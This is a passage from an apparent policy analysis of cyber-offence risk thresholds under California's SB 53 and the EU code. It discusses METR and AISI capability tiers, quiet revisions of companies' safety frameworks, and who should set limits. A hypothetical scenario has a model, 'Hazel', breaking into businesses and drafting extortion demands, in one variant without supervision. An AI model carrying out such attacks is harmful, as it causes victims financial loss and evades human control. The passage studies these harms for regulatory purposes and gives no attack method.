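These tiers are much easier to test than "meaningful uplift", but models reach them quickly. METR added the 40-hour tier in November 2025. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was completing AISI's 8-to-12-hour tasks on every attempt, which put it past tier 1. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February, a model would go from 8-hour to 40-hour tasks in about 11 months. A developer that must always keep one tier in reserve might therefore have to write a new one every year.

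The tiers also measure how much a model can do by itself. METR suggests that developers consider adding tiers for uplift, to cover models that make human attackers more effective but cannot run a long operation alone.

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. It dropped cyber offence from the voluntary policy in February 2026, but the compliance framework still sorts models into tiers for it. A company that follows the EU code couldn't have dropped cyber offence from both documents.

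It is hard to tell how demanding Anthropic's cyber tiers are. The framework's announcement mentions them but doesn't describe what puts a model in each one. Anthropic revised the tiers for all its risk categories on 2 March 2026, six days after it dropped cyber from the voluntary policy. The framework's changelog, reproduced in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), attributes the revision to "evolving threat models and capability assessments" but doesn't indicate whether the cyber tiers became stricter or looser. By July, Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers couldn't compare versions there.

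Such revisions matter because both legal regimes depend on documents that companies can rewrite. Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of the material changes, the company's account of the revision didn't make clear what had changed and in which direction, and for 30 percent it didn't mention the change at all. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

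California requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed, but readers also need a list of what changed. Neither California nor the EU requires such a list.

### A billion dollars in small attacks

Suppose criminals use a model called Hazel to extort money from 8,000 small businesses in a year. The attacks cost victims an average of $150,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total, but no victim loses more than $2 million and nobody is hurt. Hazel breaks in, copies files and drafts the demands, while the criminals choose the victims and approve each demand. Hazel's developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply and also sells the model in Europe.

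These attacks would almost certainly fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, because they are thousands of separate incidents that each cause far less than $1 billion in damage. Even if the damage were large enough, they would not meet the autonomy condition, because the criminals supervise Hazel.

The answer is less certain if one gang has Hazel attack all 8,000 businesses through the same flaw in an accounting program, with nobody supervising. The state could argue that this is a single incident, since the act doesn't define the term and tells courts to interpret the law liberally. The developer could reply that an earlier draft covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported, and that the final text omits "scheme" and "course of conduct". That is a good argument against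 adding up attacks spread over a year, but a weaker one if Hazel hits all the victims within an hour, which most people would call one incident.

Even then, the damage might not be large enough. The act counts damage to or loss of property, whether tangible or intangible. Ransom payments and destroyed files probably qualify, but lost sales and staff overtime might not. If only $60,000 of each victim's loss counts, the total is $480 million, less than half the required amount.

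SB 53 could still apply to Hazel in other ways. The definition covers foreseeable risks as well as past harm, so the developer would have to consider whether Hazel could carry out a single, unsupervised billion-dollar attack, and the small attacks would be useful evidence. If the developer promised in its framework to restrict a model with Hazel's abilities and broke that promise, the state could seek a penalty. It isn't clear whether the state could do so if the promise covered only small-scale extortion, because the act defines a framework as a set of measures against catastrophic risks.

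The EU code fits this case better. It requires the developer to analyse cyber offence whatever the size of each attack, and Hazel could significantly lower the barriers to entry if it lets beginners do what used to require skill. The developer might object that routine extortion isn't "sophisticated", but the Commission could answer that the code's description expressly includes lower barriers to entry. With 8,000 victims, the Commission's argument seems stronger.

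But whether the risk is acceptable would depend on the developer's tiers. Suppose Hazel reliably completes three-hour tasks, which is enough to break into a small business, but fails most eight-hour ones. It would stay below both of METR's tiers while contributing to $1.2 billion of harm. To act, the Commission would probably have to show that the tiers were poorly justified or that the developer had breached the AI Act itself. It is uncertain how readily the Commission would overrule a company's tiers.

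| Version of the case | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct 8,000 separate attacks | Almost certainly not a catastrophic risk | Probably cyber offence, but may fall below the developer's tiers |
| Hazel attacks all 8,000 at once, unsupervised | Uncertain | Cyber offence, and more likely to reach a tier |
| One unsupervised attack destroys $1.2 billion of property | Catastrophic risk | Cyber offence, and very likely to reach a tier |

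California could close this gap by counting a model's total damage over a year, but $1 billion would then be a very low threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $500 billion, a model that raised the cost of cybercrime by 0.2 percent would reach the threshold, and the uncertainty in the estimate is hundreds of times larger than that increase. A workable annual threshold would have to be much higher or apply only to certain kinds of harm.

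### Who should set the threshold

Raman and colleagues want regulators to set the limit because they think that self-regulation has failed to deal adequately with large-scale harms, and that risk tolerance varies too much between industries and institutions for companies to decide alone. They cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024) in which most experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds, and almost 97 percent thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment immediately if it breached one. The survey is good evidence that experts distrust self-set thresholds, but not that regulators have the skills to write better ones. Raman and colleagues accept that governments would have to build the capacity to check developers' claims.

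The companies argue mostly for flexibility. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued for lightweight requirements that can change as best practice develops, and against writing into law technical methods that may soon be outdated. It also wanted to exempt smaller developers, whose models it considered less dangerous.

A law that had named AISI's Zero Energy range as its test would soon have needed amending, because OpenAI's models beat the range at the first attempt. This is an argument only against putting tests in legislation. A regulator could still set the limit itself and revise its tests every few months.

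Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Zhu's results cast doubt on this. Many of the revisions in the study predate the act, but Zhu found no public account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which came after the duty to justify material modifications took effect. This doesn't prove a violation, because the act doesn't define a material modification.

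Thresholds that companies set for themselves are also hard to compare, which puts pressure on stricter companies to match weaker ones. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any company could exceed. Its lowest level would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete AISI's cyber range The Last Ones from start to finish within a fixed computing budget. An outside tester could check this fairly easily, but Anterola and colleagues note that no regulator is responsible for enforcing a shared minimum. Mythos Preview crossed the lowest level in April, so the proposal would now need higher levels to distinguish between the strongest models.

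By June 2026, Anthropic wanted the law to require more than transparency. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed a US law covering offensive cyber operations and three other risks. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but they would have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator examine their models and dispute their conclusions. The law would require Anthropic to report regularly on cyber risk, which its voluntary policy doesn't.

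The proposal also includes options for blocking dangerous models. If the company's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and forbid it to act on its own assessment. The evaluator's judgement would then matter most. The proposal doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as "significant". It also recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, and that definition might miss Hazel for the same reasons.

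The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, as the administration calls AI, on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist.

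The reported deadlines cover controls and auditing but don't include a cyber threshold. An auditor could usefully check whether a company had followed its own threshold, but would have less basis for judging whether that threshold was strict enough.

The accord doesn't appear to displace SB 53, because the act yields to federal law but not to voluntary promises. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. Federal agencies could therefore limit California's law by writing weaker terms into their contracts, without Congress passing a law.
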